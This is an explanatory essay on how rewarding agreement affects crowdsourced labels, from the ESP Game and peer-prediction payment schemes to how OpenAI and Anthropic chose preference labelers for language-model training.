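*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP Game, a website built to collect labels for images on the web. The labels would help search engines and programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The site paired players at random and gave them no way to communicate. Both players saw the same image and typed words until they had a word in common, though they didn't have to type it at the same moment. That word became a label for the image, and the pair moved on to the next one. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 images and earned a large bonus for finishing them all.

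Players were told only to "think like each other" and type the same word, not to describe the picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish still expected good labels, because the two strangers had only the picture in common, and typing something related to it was the easiest way to match. In their example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", so the label is "purse". They worried that players might all agree to type "a" for every picture, but random pairing makes this hard to organize, and the site could pair players with recordings of earlier games if it happened.

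In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish tested the quality of these labels in three ways:

- They picked ten labels at random, including "car", "dog" and "smiling", and looked at the images that had them. Every image fitted its label.
- They asked 15 people to type six words describing each of 20 images. For every image, at least five of the game's six labels appeared somewhere in these descriptions, and the game had also collected the three words that people used most.
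- They showed another 15 people the labels. On average, these people would have used 5.1 of an image's six labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and thought that only 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

These are good results for accuracy, but the tests mainly check whether the labels fit the picture, and "car" fits every picture of a car. The tests don't show how many of the describers' less common words the game missed.

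Players had much less at stake than paid labelers. They earned no wage, lost only time when they failed to match, and got no rating of the quality of their work. They did see a running count of the images they and their partner had agreed on. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that the site also had a scoreboard of the top players, which it updated daily. A reporter for Science News found it hard to stop playing and kept hoping to match the anonymous partner, partly to climb that list. People can evidently care about matching even when their job doesn't depend on it.

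### A program that never saw the pictures

Once a pair had agreed on a word, it became off limits for that image. Later players saw the word beside the picture but couldn't use it, which von Ahn and Dabbish hoped would push them toward more specific words. Google ran its own version of the game from 2006 to 2011, and Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that its labels were still generic:

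- Of the 496 images labeled "guy", 81% also had the label "man".
- Of the 85 images labeled "clouds", 68% also had the label "sky".
- More than 10% of the off-limits words were colors, and "black" alone made up 3.3% of all labels.
- Players tended to add words like "building" instead of "terraced house".

Robertson and colleagues then wrote a program that played with human partners but had no access to the picture. It predicted the next label from the off-limits words alone:

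1. It started with how common each possible label was across all images.
2. For each off-limits word, it looked up how often that word had come before the possible label on other images.
3. It blended this figure, with a weight of 15%, with how common the off-limits word was overall, with a weight of 85%. This kept a combination that had never occurred from getting a probability of zero.
4. It multiplied the figures together and rescaled the results so that the probabilities of all labels added up to 1.

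Suppose "sky" is off limits and the program is choosing between "clouds" and "car". In this invented example, "clouds" makes up 1% of all labels and "car" 1.5%, so "car" would be the better guess if nothing else were known. But "sky" came earlier on 60% of the images labeled "clouds" and on only 5% of those labeled "car", and it appears on 10% of images overall. The calculation is:

- "clouds": 0.01 × (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10) = 0.00175
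- "car": 0.015 × (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10) = 0.00139

The program therefore tries "clouds" first. In one real game, the off-limits words were "car" and "suv". The program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and matched its partner on "truck".

The test covered 205 games. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Images | Number | Program matched its partner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,335 | 69% |
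| With at least one off-limits word | 1,105 | 81% |
| With no off-limits words | 230 | About 11% |

The program did badly on new images, where it could only try the most common labels. A person had to look at an image to give it its first label. After that, the program could often guess a word that a person would type next.

It typed about four words per image, and only 17% of its words led to a match. But the matching word was typically the second one on the partner's own list, so the matches didn't rely on strange words that partners typed after running out of ideas.

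Under the game's rules, each of these matches counted as agreement between two players about a picture, although only one of them had seen it. Two copies of the program would agree on their first word every time without either seeing the picture. A project that collects preferences could run a similar test by checking how often a program given only the lengths of two responses picks the same one as its labelers. A high figure wouldn't prove that the labelers were guessing, because people may prefer longer responses. Similarly, the success of the ESP Game program doesn't prove that the players ignored the pictures.

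### How much a label adds

Robertson and colleagues measured how informative a label is by how hard it was to predict:

information = −log2(predicted probability of the label)

Information is measured in bits, and each additional bit means that the label was half as likely. If an image already has the labels "sunset" and "sky", and the model gives "red" a probability of 1/16, adding "red" provides 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. If the existing labels are "face" and "nose" and the probability of "red" is 1/512, the same word provides 9 bits, so it adds more information about the second image even if it is correct for both.

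If all 4,958 words in the data had been equally likely, every label would have provided 12.3 bits. The first label on an image provided 9.2 bits on average, and the fifth provided 7.5. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because knowing the first four labels makes the fifth easier to guess. But off-limits words didn't make each new label more informative than the last.

Individual players' lists showed the opposite trend. Their first word for an image averaged 8.7 bits, and words from the fifth onward averaged 11.7. Players could think of less predictable words but tried them later, and by then they had often matched on something more obvious.

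Players trying to predict the majority's answer would produce this pattern, but obvious words may also simply come to mind first. The people who described images for von Ahn and Dabbish had no partner to match, and the words they used most were also among the game's labels. So some of the generic labeling was probably not caused by the scoring. To find out how much the scoring contributed, researchers would need to have people label the same pictures with and without a partner and compare all their words.

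### Why common words win

Robertson and colleagues point out that a player who recognizes an oak gains little by typing "oak", because her partner is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green". She also has time to try only about two words per image, since a pair that wants to finish all 15 images has ten seconds for each, and human players took about five seconds per word.

Jain and Parkes analyzed this choice mathematically. In their model, players want to match as early as possible and don't care which word they match on. Each player first chooses how hard to think. With low effort, she draws words from the most common ones that fit the picture, and with high effort, from all the words that fit. She then decides what order to type them in.

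If a player's partner types common words first, her best reply is to do the same, whatever the distribution of word frequencies. Low effort is also her best choice unless all words are equally common, even against a partner who makes a high effort. Two players who both make a high effort and type their common words first would each match sooner by switching to low effort. The model doesn't assume that thinking harder is tiring, so players can produce generic labels without being lazy.

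Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that schemes rewarding two people for giving similar answers can draw out only common knowledge, meaning what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on. A player who recognizes a woodcock may therefore type "bird", because she can't be sure that her partner recognizes it too. As a result, the game's labels could be correct but uninformative.

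A labeler choosing between two responses usually can't give a vaguer answer that is still true. If she expects most people to disagree with her, she can match them only by misreporting her preference, so the ESP Game's generally correct labels are weak evidence that preference data would be accurate too.

In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) analyzed a case closer to labeling, in which people have graded impressions but only two possible answers. For example, labelers might be asked to call a response harmful if it seems more harmful than a cutoff slightly above the average impression. A labeler whose impression is barely over the cutoff knows it partly reflects her own quirks, so she expects other people's impressions to be closer to the average. The chance that another labeler is also over the cutoff is then just under half,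 so if she is paid only for matching, she should answer "harmless".

Once labelers like her switch, the effective cutoff is higher, and the people just above it have the same reason to switch. In Frongillo and colleagues' example, this continues until everyone answers "harmless" to everything. If the cutoff had started below the average, everyone would end up answering "harmful".

This is a mathematical result about people who keep adjusting to each other, and real labelers may adjust too little to reach that outcome. ESP players kept typing words about the pictures, but they had thousands of words to choose from and no way to settle on one. Labelers with only two options could easily notice which answer usually matches.

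### Off-limits words and points for rarer labels

Off-limits words forced players to find new labels but also gave them a hint. Bodoff and Vaknin tested this in *Don’t Look Here* (2013) by randomly assigning 40 volunteers to two versions of the game. In the usual version, players could see the off-limits words. In the other, they learned that a word was off limits only if they typed it.

Players who could see the words suggested labels closer in meaning to them, with an average similarity of 0.21 compared with 0.18 when the words were hidden (0 means unrelated). The labels collected for each image were also more alike, at 0.24 compared with 0.17. The first difference is small, and the statistical test probably overstates the certainty because it treated 572 results from 40 people as independent.

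Bodoff and Vaknin suggest that seeing "dog" may bring "animal" to mind. Players may also have used the visible words to coordinate, expecting their partners to think of something related. Either would reduce variety, so hiding the words seems like an easy improvement. But the experiment had no version without off-limits words, so it doesn't show that players would do better without them.

Google tried to reward specific labels by varying the points for a match between 50 and 150. Robertson and colleagues found that the points were only weakly related to how rare a word was. When their program aimed for the most points instead of the most matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time, so a player who wanted a high score had almost no reason to change what she typed.

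They proposed awarding points in proportion to a label's information, an idea related to payment rules for crowdworkers that reward surprising matches. "Red" would then earn less beside "sunset" and "sky" than beside "face" and "nose". They also proposed delaying matches on obvious words, so that "frigate bird" could match immediately but "black" only after ten seconds. They did not test either idea on players.

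Jain and Parkes's analysis gives some support for rewarding rare words. If players care only about matching on the rarest word possible, and both make the same effort, typing rare words first becomes a stable strategy. High effort also becomes stable if word frequencies resemble those of English and the points are set suitably. But two players who both make a low effort still have no reason to change, so the reward can lead to better labels but doesn't guarantee them. In the model, every word fits the picture, so the analysis can't show whether players would start matching on rare but wrong words.

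*KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009) changed the game itself by adding a third player who tries to stop the other two from matching. This blocker has seven seconds to list forbidden words, which the pair can't see. The pair lose five seconds whenever they type one of them, so the most predictable label is risky.

*Karido* (Steinmayr, Wieser and colleagues, 2011) does not reward players for matching words. Both players see the same nine similar pictures, and one describes a chosen picture until the other picks it out. If all nine show a red car, "red" and "car" don't help, so the describer has to find something more specific. Over six weeks, *Karido* collected 2.0 new labels per round, compared with 1.2 in a version of the ESP Game that used the same collection of artworks. The comparison is rough, because a round of *Karido* covers several pictures and generally lasts longer, and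 every player in the trial had a simulated partner.

*Karido* checks a label by whether it helps someone find the right picture, so a describer gains nothing by guessing which word other people would choose. This works only because the game has a correct picture to check against, so it wouldn't work for matters of taste.

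## Crowdworkers paid or penalized for matching other workers

Crowdworkers have been paid to match strangers' answers, as ESP Game players did for points. Since about 2010, researchers using Amazon Mechanical Turk and similar sites have tested bonuses for workers who agree with each other and penalties for those who disagree. On questions with a correct answer, these incentives usually made workers more accurate or had no clear effect. Theory predicts problems when a worker's honest answer is unpopular, but few experiments have tested this, and hardly any have used questions about matters of taste.

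### Matching on questions with a correct answer

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes for workers describing a website's content. They used five questions with checkable answers to score the 2,055 workers who finished. Workers in the control group got 2.08 right on average. Those who faced a penalty for disagreeing with the majority got 2.54, and those who could earn a reward for agreeing got 2.42.

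The experiment doesn't show that penalties work better than rewards. Only the penalty had a statistically significant effect, but the two schemes were just 0.12 of a question apart, and with so many schemes to compare, one could reach significance by chance. Workers never saw a score, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing that agreement affects pay, rather than the effect of agreement feedback. According to *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014), Shaw's team concluded that workers judged more objectively because they thought about how others would respond.

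Faltings and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for giving the same count as one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than comparing workers with an answer key did. Workers also improved when they were told only that their answers would later be used to evaluate other people. These workers had nobody to match, so they were probably just being more careful.

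Matching works well for counting nouns because a worker's honest answer is also their best guess at what others will answer. A worker who carefully counts 13 nouns can expect another careful worker to count 13 too. Faltings and colleagues add that the possible answers in these earlier experiments were about equally likely, so workers had no popular answer to default to.

They also mention an experiment by Harris that involved more judgment, in which workers rated how well job applications fitted a job description and their pay depended on agreeing with an experienced recruiter. The incentives made them more accurate, and rewards worked better than penalties. This gain is harder to interpret, because a worker could get closer to the recruiter's ratings by reading the applications more carefully or by learning what the recruiter liked.

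*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a trial in which Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Some earned more for being close to the truth, some earned more for being close to the predictions of a team of top forecasters, and the rest had no incentive to be accurate. People paid to predict the top forecasters' answers were almost as accurate as those paid for being close to the truth, spent as much time on the questions, and consulted as many sources. Both groups were significantly more accurate than the people with no incentive.

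So people who try to predict others' answers don't necessarily judge worse. But Lehmann points out that these participants may have assumed top forecasters would be close to the truth, in which case the best way to match them was to look for the truth. A labeler comparing two condolence notes can't use this strategy, because there is no such truth to look for.

### Learning from the mix of gold items

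Workers can also pick up an expected answer from the gold items. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* by changing how often each answer was correct among the gold items. Workers judged whether products in an online shop matched a customer's search. For the search "iphone", an iPhone counted as "Matching" and an iPhone case as "Not Matching". Workers could also choose "Off Topic" or "Spam".

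Each worker started with 20 gold items and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary ones. After a mistake, the worker learned the correct answer and the reason for it. Workers who made too many mistakes got a warning and then had to leave.

Five groups of workers judged the same ordinary items, 83% of which were "Not Matching". Only the gold items differed.

| Gold items that were "Not Matching" | Average worker's accuracy | "Not Matching" items that the average worker caught | "Not Matching" answers that were correct |
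|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, workers answered "Not Matching" about 64% of the time in the first group (0.704 × 0.83 / 0.909) and about 75% in the last. The gold items seem to have shifted workers' answers on identical material by about 11 percentage points. This shift is small given how much the gold items changed, so workers were evidently still looking at the products.

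Learning may not explain the whole shift. A worker who tends to answer "Matching" is more likely to pass a test on which "Matching" is usually correct, so the tests may have selected different kinds of workers for each group. The groups were also small, and only 17 to 37 workers in each passed the initial test.

Individual workers were most accurate when 84% of the gold items were "Not Matching", which was close to the share among the ordinary items. But the majority vote was 85% accurate in that group, compared with 87.7% in the group with 47%, so choosing gold items by individual accuracy alone would have produced a worse dataset. Le and colleagues suggest that workers who expect one answer overlook the exceptions. The majority vote can correct a mistake that only one or two workers make, but it will be wrong if several overlook the same exception.

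If the longer response were correct on most gold items in a preference project, labelers would get a similar clue. The project could remove it fairly easily by balancing the items so that the longer and shorter responses are correct equally often.

### When matching pays

A flat bonus for matching another worker rewards honest answers only from workers who expect to be in the majority. Suppose a worker prefers response B but expects 60% of other workers to choose A, and she earns the bonus if she matches one of them, picked at random. She has a 60% chance of the bonus if she chooses A and a 40% chance if she chooses B, so she earns more on average by misreporting her preference.

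Faltings and colleagues propose paying more for matches on rarer answers, a scheme they call the peer truth serum:

bonus for a match = constant / usual share of that answer

Suppose that on earlier items, 70% of answers were A and 30% were B. If the constant is $1, the worker's expected earnings are:

| Her answer | Chance of a match | Flat bonus of $1 | Scaled bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $0.60 | 0.6 / 0.7 = $0.86 |
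| B | 40% | $0.40 | 0.4 / 0.3 = $1.33 |

She is still more likely to match if she chooses A, but she now expects to earn more by choosing B. Her own preference for B is weak evidence that B is popular on this item, which raises her estimate of B's share from the usual 30% to 40%. With two possible answers, the scaled bonus favors B whenever she expects B to be more popular than usual.

The argument needs several assumptions:

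- The other workers answer honestly.
- Before she judged the item, she expected the usual 70–30 split.
- Her own preference raises her estimate of that answer's share by a larger factor than it raises any other answer's.
- She wants to maximize her average earnings, and the extra money is worth the effort of reading the item.

The second assumption often fails on matters of taste. Suppose A is a long, warm condolence note and B is a plain one. The worker prefers B but expects only 20% of the others to choose it, because she can see that people like notes such as A. She would earn 0.2 / 0.3, or $0.67, for choosing B and 0.8 / 0.7, or $1.14, for choosing A, so even the scaled bonus rewards her for predicting the majority's choice.

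The right "usual share" for a preference comparison is also unclear. If labeling software randomizes which response appears as A, then A and B each win about half the time. Dividing by one half doubles both bonuses, so the worker faces the same choice as with a flat bonus. To avoid this, a project would have to record something more meaningful than A or B, such as whether the worker chose the longer response.

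Workers could also exploit the scheme together. If everyone always chose B, each worker would earn $3.33 (1 / 0.3) on every item. Faltings and colleagues suggest calculating the shares from a group of similar tasks and keeping them hidden from workers. If everyone then chose B on these tasks, its share would rise to 100% and the bonus would fall to $1.

### A false hint about a crowd

Faltings and colleagues tested their scheme on a bias they had created. Workers counted the phones, cameras, camcorders and binoculars in a crowd photo that contained 34. Some workers first read that images like this one showed 60 devices on average, some read that the average was 34, and others got no hint.

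Under the flat matching scheme, workers earned one cent, plus four cents if their count was within one of another worker's. Under the scaled scheme, they earned one cent, plus one cent for a match near the announced average or six cents for a match anywhere else. The researchers got this one-to-six ratio by assuming that 60% of answers would fall near the announced average and 10% in each of four other ranges.

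The table shows how far the workers' average count was from 34:

| Payment | No hint | False hint of 60 | Correct hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Flat matching bonus | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Scaled matching bonus | Not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |

The false hint clearly made workers on fixed pay less accurate. With a flat matching bonus, the error after the false hint was 3.34 instead of 5.63, but the change was not significant. Flat matching pay did not worsen the bias here, though in theory it can. The task may explain this, because a worker who has counted 36 devices can reasonably expect another careful worker to have counted about 36 too, whatever the hint.

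The scaled bonus cut the error to 0.80, significantly lower than with fixed pay (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the flat bonus was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Another result suggests caution about all these differences. The researchers also tried a fixed payment of one cent, and after the false hint these workers' average was off by only 2.84. Two groups with no bonus therefore differed more from each other than the flat-bonus group did from the five-cent group. The researchers ran the payment schemes at different times instead of assigning workers to them at random, so the groups may have contained different kinds of workers.

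The scaled bonus may also have worked partly as a hint. Workers who read that a match near 60 would earn one cent and any other match six cents could easily have concluded that 60 was wrong. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that they could discourage answers near 60 only because they knew about the bias in advance. A company collecting preferences may not know which popular answer its labelers are drawn to.

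### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec had already proposed a scheme that does without a usual share. In his Bayesian truth serum, which he published in *Science* in 2004, each person answers a question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer then earns this score:

score = log (actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

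The average here is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

This should encourage honesty because people expect the answer they prefer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. Suppose people who prefer the plain condolence note expect 40% of others to agree with them, while people who prefer the warm note expect only 20% to choose the plain one. Someone who prefers the plain note expects other people's lower guesses to pull the average prediction for it below 40%. Likewise, someone who prefers the warm note thinks its share is 80% and expects the average prediction for it to be lower.

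They can't both be right. If 30% of people actually choose the plain note, the average prediction for it will be about 25%, so "plain" scores about 0.20 and "warm" about −0.05. But answering honestly gave each of them the best chance of a high score. The predictions concern the item itself, so the scheme can still work when a labeler knows that her preference is unusual.

The full scheme also scores the predictions for accuracy. Prelec's proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs and update them in a mathematically ideal way, that the group is large, and that everyone else is honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) acknowledge in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions, so they tested whether the scheme still works.

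In one experiment, 117 students said which of 60 names and terms they recognized. The researchers had invented 20 of these, including a film called *School for Dogs*. Some students earned money according to their truth-serum scores and, after each item, saw what each answer would have paid. Others earned 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

| Items that students claimed to recognize | Flat payment | Truth serum | 25 cents per claim | Truth serum plus 25 cents per claim |
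|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 58% | 54% | 77% | 56% |
| Invented | 24% | 13% | 55% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims by nearly half, and by much more among students with a reason to exaggerate. In the group with both incentives, false claims also fell by about 18 percentage points during the survey, as students saw which answers paid. In a follow-up, Weaver and Prelec neither told the 27 participants how they calculated the payments nor asked them to be honest. These participants also made fewer false claims toward the end.

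The follow-up is relevant to the worry that labelers will conform, because people seem to have learned from item-by-item feedback which answers paid, and then given those answers more often. In this case the honest answers paid, but if the payments had favored the majority's answer, people could presumably have learned that just as easily.

A truth-serum score rewards honesty only if enough other people are honest. In an earlier experiment, Weaver and Prelec calculated these scores for a group of people who were paid only for claiming to recognize things. So many of them exaggerated that claiming to recognize an invented item would have earned a higher score than admitting they didn't recognize it.

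Results for opinions are less encouraging. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in Britain how far they agreed with seven statements, on subjects such as free will and whether torture can be morally permissible. An earlier study had found that the truth serum changed answers to four of the seven. This study found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary payment for any statement, although one very narrowly missed the threshold.

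The truth serum may still be useful, since most people probably had no reason to hide their views on free will and there may have been little dishonesty to correct. Schoenegger and Verheyen also found weak evidence that asking people to predict others' answers, with no truth-serum bonus, can change their own. On one of the seven items, people who made a prediction alongside their answer responded differently from people who answered everything first. If that result holds up, a labeling project that asks for predictions could influence the preferences it is meant to measure.

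When Faltings and colleagues tried a simplified version of the truth serum on the crowd photo, workers' average count was off by 7.2 without a hint and by 11.7 after the false hint, both worse than under any other scheme. About 28% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and the researchers concluded that the rules confused people. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty without a known correct answer, judges the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. He attributes this partly to their complexity, which makes them hard to explain to participants and therefore hard to test.

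### Players who stopped reporting what they saw

Schemes that compare workers only with each other can also reward them for ignoring the items. If everyone else gives the same answer to every item, a worker does best by giving it too. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing only their own answer and the answers contain no information about the items.

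In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people would end up there. Workers on Mechanical Turk played children who had visited a house on Halloween. M&M's made up 20% of the candies at one type of house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on what that player and the others had claimed. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims.

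One version was close to an ordinary flat bonus for matching. In each round, a player earned $1.50 for making the same claim as another randomly chosen player and $0.10 otherwise, and was paid the average over all rounds. Players could expect $0.98 per round if everyone was honest, but got $1.50 if everyone always made the same claim.

About a third of the players started out honest. By the end, all the players in 36% of the games were claiming gummy bears every time, and players had settled on honesty in fewer than 4% of the games. Players explained afterward that they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears because those were slightly more common, at 55% of all candies.

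When matching on M&M's paid more than matching on gummy bears, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues then tried two payment rules that were more complicated and made it unattractive for everyone to give the same answer. Players mostly stopped doing so, but they did not settle on honest answers in any of these games.

Other workers received a flat $0.90 per round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that matching schemes can do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically. The flat-rate workers also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the difference in honesty isn't entirely due to the payment.

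Faltings and colleagues object that this was a repeated game with no real work, very unlike normal crowdwork. Players had nothing to do but look at a candy and think about the payment table. The instructions also stressed that players could claim either kind of candy, and they played with the same few people every round. Crowdworkers usually don't know who else is judging an item and may never see the others' answers.

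The objection is strong for people who do a single short task but weaker for labelers who get feedback on the same job for months. Real work also makes uninformative answers more tempting in one respect, because a labeler who always chooses the longer response doesn't have to read both. But fixed pay gives her no reason to read them either. Gao and colleagues think matching schemes may be better suited to tasks where honest answers take a lot of effort.

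### Checking some answers against trusted ones

Agreement can look genuine even if nobody has read the material. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays. Every student can see at a glance how long an essay is and whether it has obvious grammatical mistakes. If they all grade by length, their grades will match while still varying from essay to essay. The earlier remedies made it unprofitable to give every item the same answer, but they don't prevent this kind of agreement.

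The three researchers proved that no scheme of this general kind that compares students only with each other can guarantee that honest, careful grading earns the most. Such a scheme cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. They recommend having a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, mark a random sample of the essays. Students would earn a reward for agreeing with that grader on the sampled essays and a fixed amount for the rest.

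An invented example shows how many essays the assistant would have to mark. Suppose a student who reads carefully matches the trusted grade 80% of the time, while one who goes by length matches it 50% of the time. A match is worth $1, and careful reading costs the student the equivalent of 6 cents per essay. If the assistant marks a share *p* of the essays, careful reading pays when

*p* × (0.80 − 0.50) ≥ 0.06

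so it is enough to mark 20% of them.

It might seem that paying students to match each other on the remaining essays would reduce the need for checks, but it can increase it. If all the other students grade by length, a student who does the same always matches them. Suppose a student who reads carefully would match them only half the time, and so lose 50 cents on average for each essay the assistant doesn't mark. Careful reading then pays only when

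*p* × 0.30 − (1 − *p*) × 0.50 ≥ 0.06

which means the assistant would have to mark at least 70% of the essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved, under some further assumptions, that for every suitable matching scheme they knew of, adding it to the checks never reduces the number needed to make honest grading the best outcome for everyone. They also report that their own system of checks and fixed rewards worked well over three years in a large class.

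The remedy depends on the trusted grader being right on average, so it doesn't work for matters of taste. A preference project could limit its checks to clear-cut gold items, which honest labelers pass without guessing, and pay a fixed amount for everything else. But labelers would have to believe that the project never checks them on a close call.

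## Preference labelers at AI companies

When AI companies first trained language models on people's preferences, their own researchers were the trusted graders. OpenAI hired and kept labelers who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic chose not to select for agreement. Both companies described their methods in detail but have published less about the people who label data for newer models, so the clearest accounts of this work are several years old.

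### Choosing labelers by agreement or by their writing

Early results gave researchers a reason to care about agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which people chose among four texts. The project's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their paid labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random choices would have matched 25% of the time.

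OpenAI supervised its labelers closely in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labelers, and wrote instructions.
2. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.
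3. During the main work, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool that other labelers also answered. The researchers could then show labelers where they had disagreed, to help them improve.
4. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons to measure how often each labeler agreed with them. They fired the lowest performers.

These labelers therefore learned, on at least some comparisons, whether they had matched the expected answer, and they could lose the job if they matched too rarely. The researchers don't mention showing them a running score. Some features of the project may have reduced the pressure to match: labelers earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, had space in the software to explain their decisions, and wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post.

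*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tested applicants before hiring about 40 of them as labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own, using a "soft" cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded applicants' answers to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups applicants felt able to judge. The description doesn't mention whether applicants learned their scores.

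Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences", and he treats labelers as stand-ins for the designers. On that view, matching the researchers' preferences was part of the job. But for borderline cases, the final evaluation instructions told labelers to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A labeler with unusual tastes could have found it hard to follow that instruction and still match the researchers.

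For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges, so they checked the workers' writing instead of their choices. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.

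Anthropic's workers mostly used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic calculated their agreement with its researchers only afterwards, so they had no agreement score to try to raise as they worked. They were unlikely to lose the work over an unusual preference, though they might over a dull conversation. Anthropic also left out comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, which removed many of the close calls where workers would be most tempted to guess the expected answer.

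### Comparing the agreement figures

The right-hand column below shows these projects' figures after the same correction for chance that kappa uses. The correction assumes that random answers would match 25% of the time in the early project and 50% in the others.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Early project: researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| Early project: labelers with researchers | 38% or 46% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
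| OpenAI summaries: researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI summaries: labelers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT: labelers who passed the test, with each other | 73% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT: labelers who never took the test, with each other | 77% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic: crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Researchers agreed with each other about equally in the first two projects, but labelers agreed with researchers much more in the second. The summary labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other.

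In a simple model, one summary in each pair is the researchers' favorite, and each researcher independently picks it with the same probability. If two researchers agree 73% of the time, that probability is about 84% (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). A labeler who agrees with a researcher 77% of the time must then pick the favorite about 90% of the time (0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.77). Under this model, the labelers would have picked the researchers' favorite more often than a typical researcher did.

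Labelers could produce this result by learning to predict the researchers' choices, or by sharing the researchers' standard and applying it more carefully because it was their job. The difference could also be due to chance, since the margins of error were 2 and 4 percentage points.

Discussion had a larger effect. The summary researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Even experts who presumably had little to fear from each other could resolve nearly all their disagreements by talking. The figure doesn't show how often one persuaded the other and how often one gave in.

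The InstructGPT figures are evidence against the idea that screening makes labelers think alike. Labelers who passed the screening test agreed with each other less often than people from the same hiring companies who never took it, and the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. This is possibly because the researchers also wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which may have brought in a wider range of views. The two sets of labelers may also have judged different material.

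In principle, though, screening can narrow the range of preferences in a dataset without anyone changing an answer. Suppose half of the applicants share the researchers' tastes and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 65%. On a 100-item test with a cutoff of 75%, about 91% of the first half would pass and about 2% of the second. Nearly everyone hired would share the researchers' tastes, so their answers would look conformist even if every labeler was honest. Applicants with different tastes who needed the job would also have a reason to guess what the researchers wanted.

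Training doesn't necessarily make labelers' judgments very different from the general public's. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared well-educated in-house annotators who had gone through several rounds of training with people hired from the general public. On 209 pairs of responses, the two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts only 4.5% of the time. In the rest, one group called the responses equally good and the other did not. The questions included mathematics and logic, where both groups could often find a correct answer, so the result may not extend to matters of taste.

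Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is what we would expect if its workers felt free to use their own standards, but less careful work or harder comparisons would also lower the rate. The gap between it and OpenAI's 77% therefore doesn't measure conformity.

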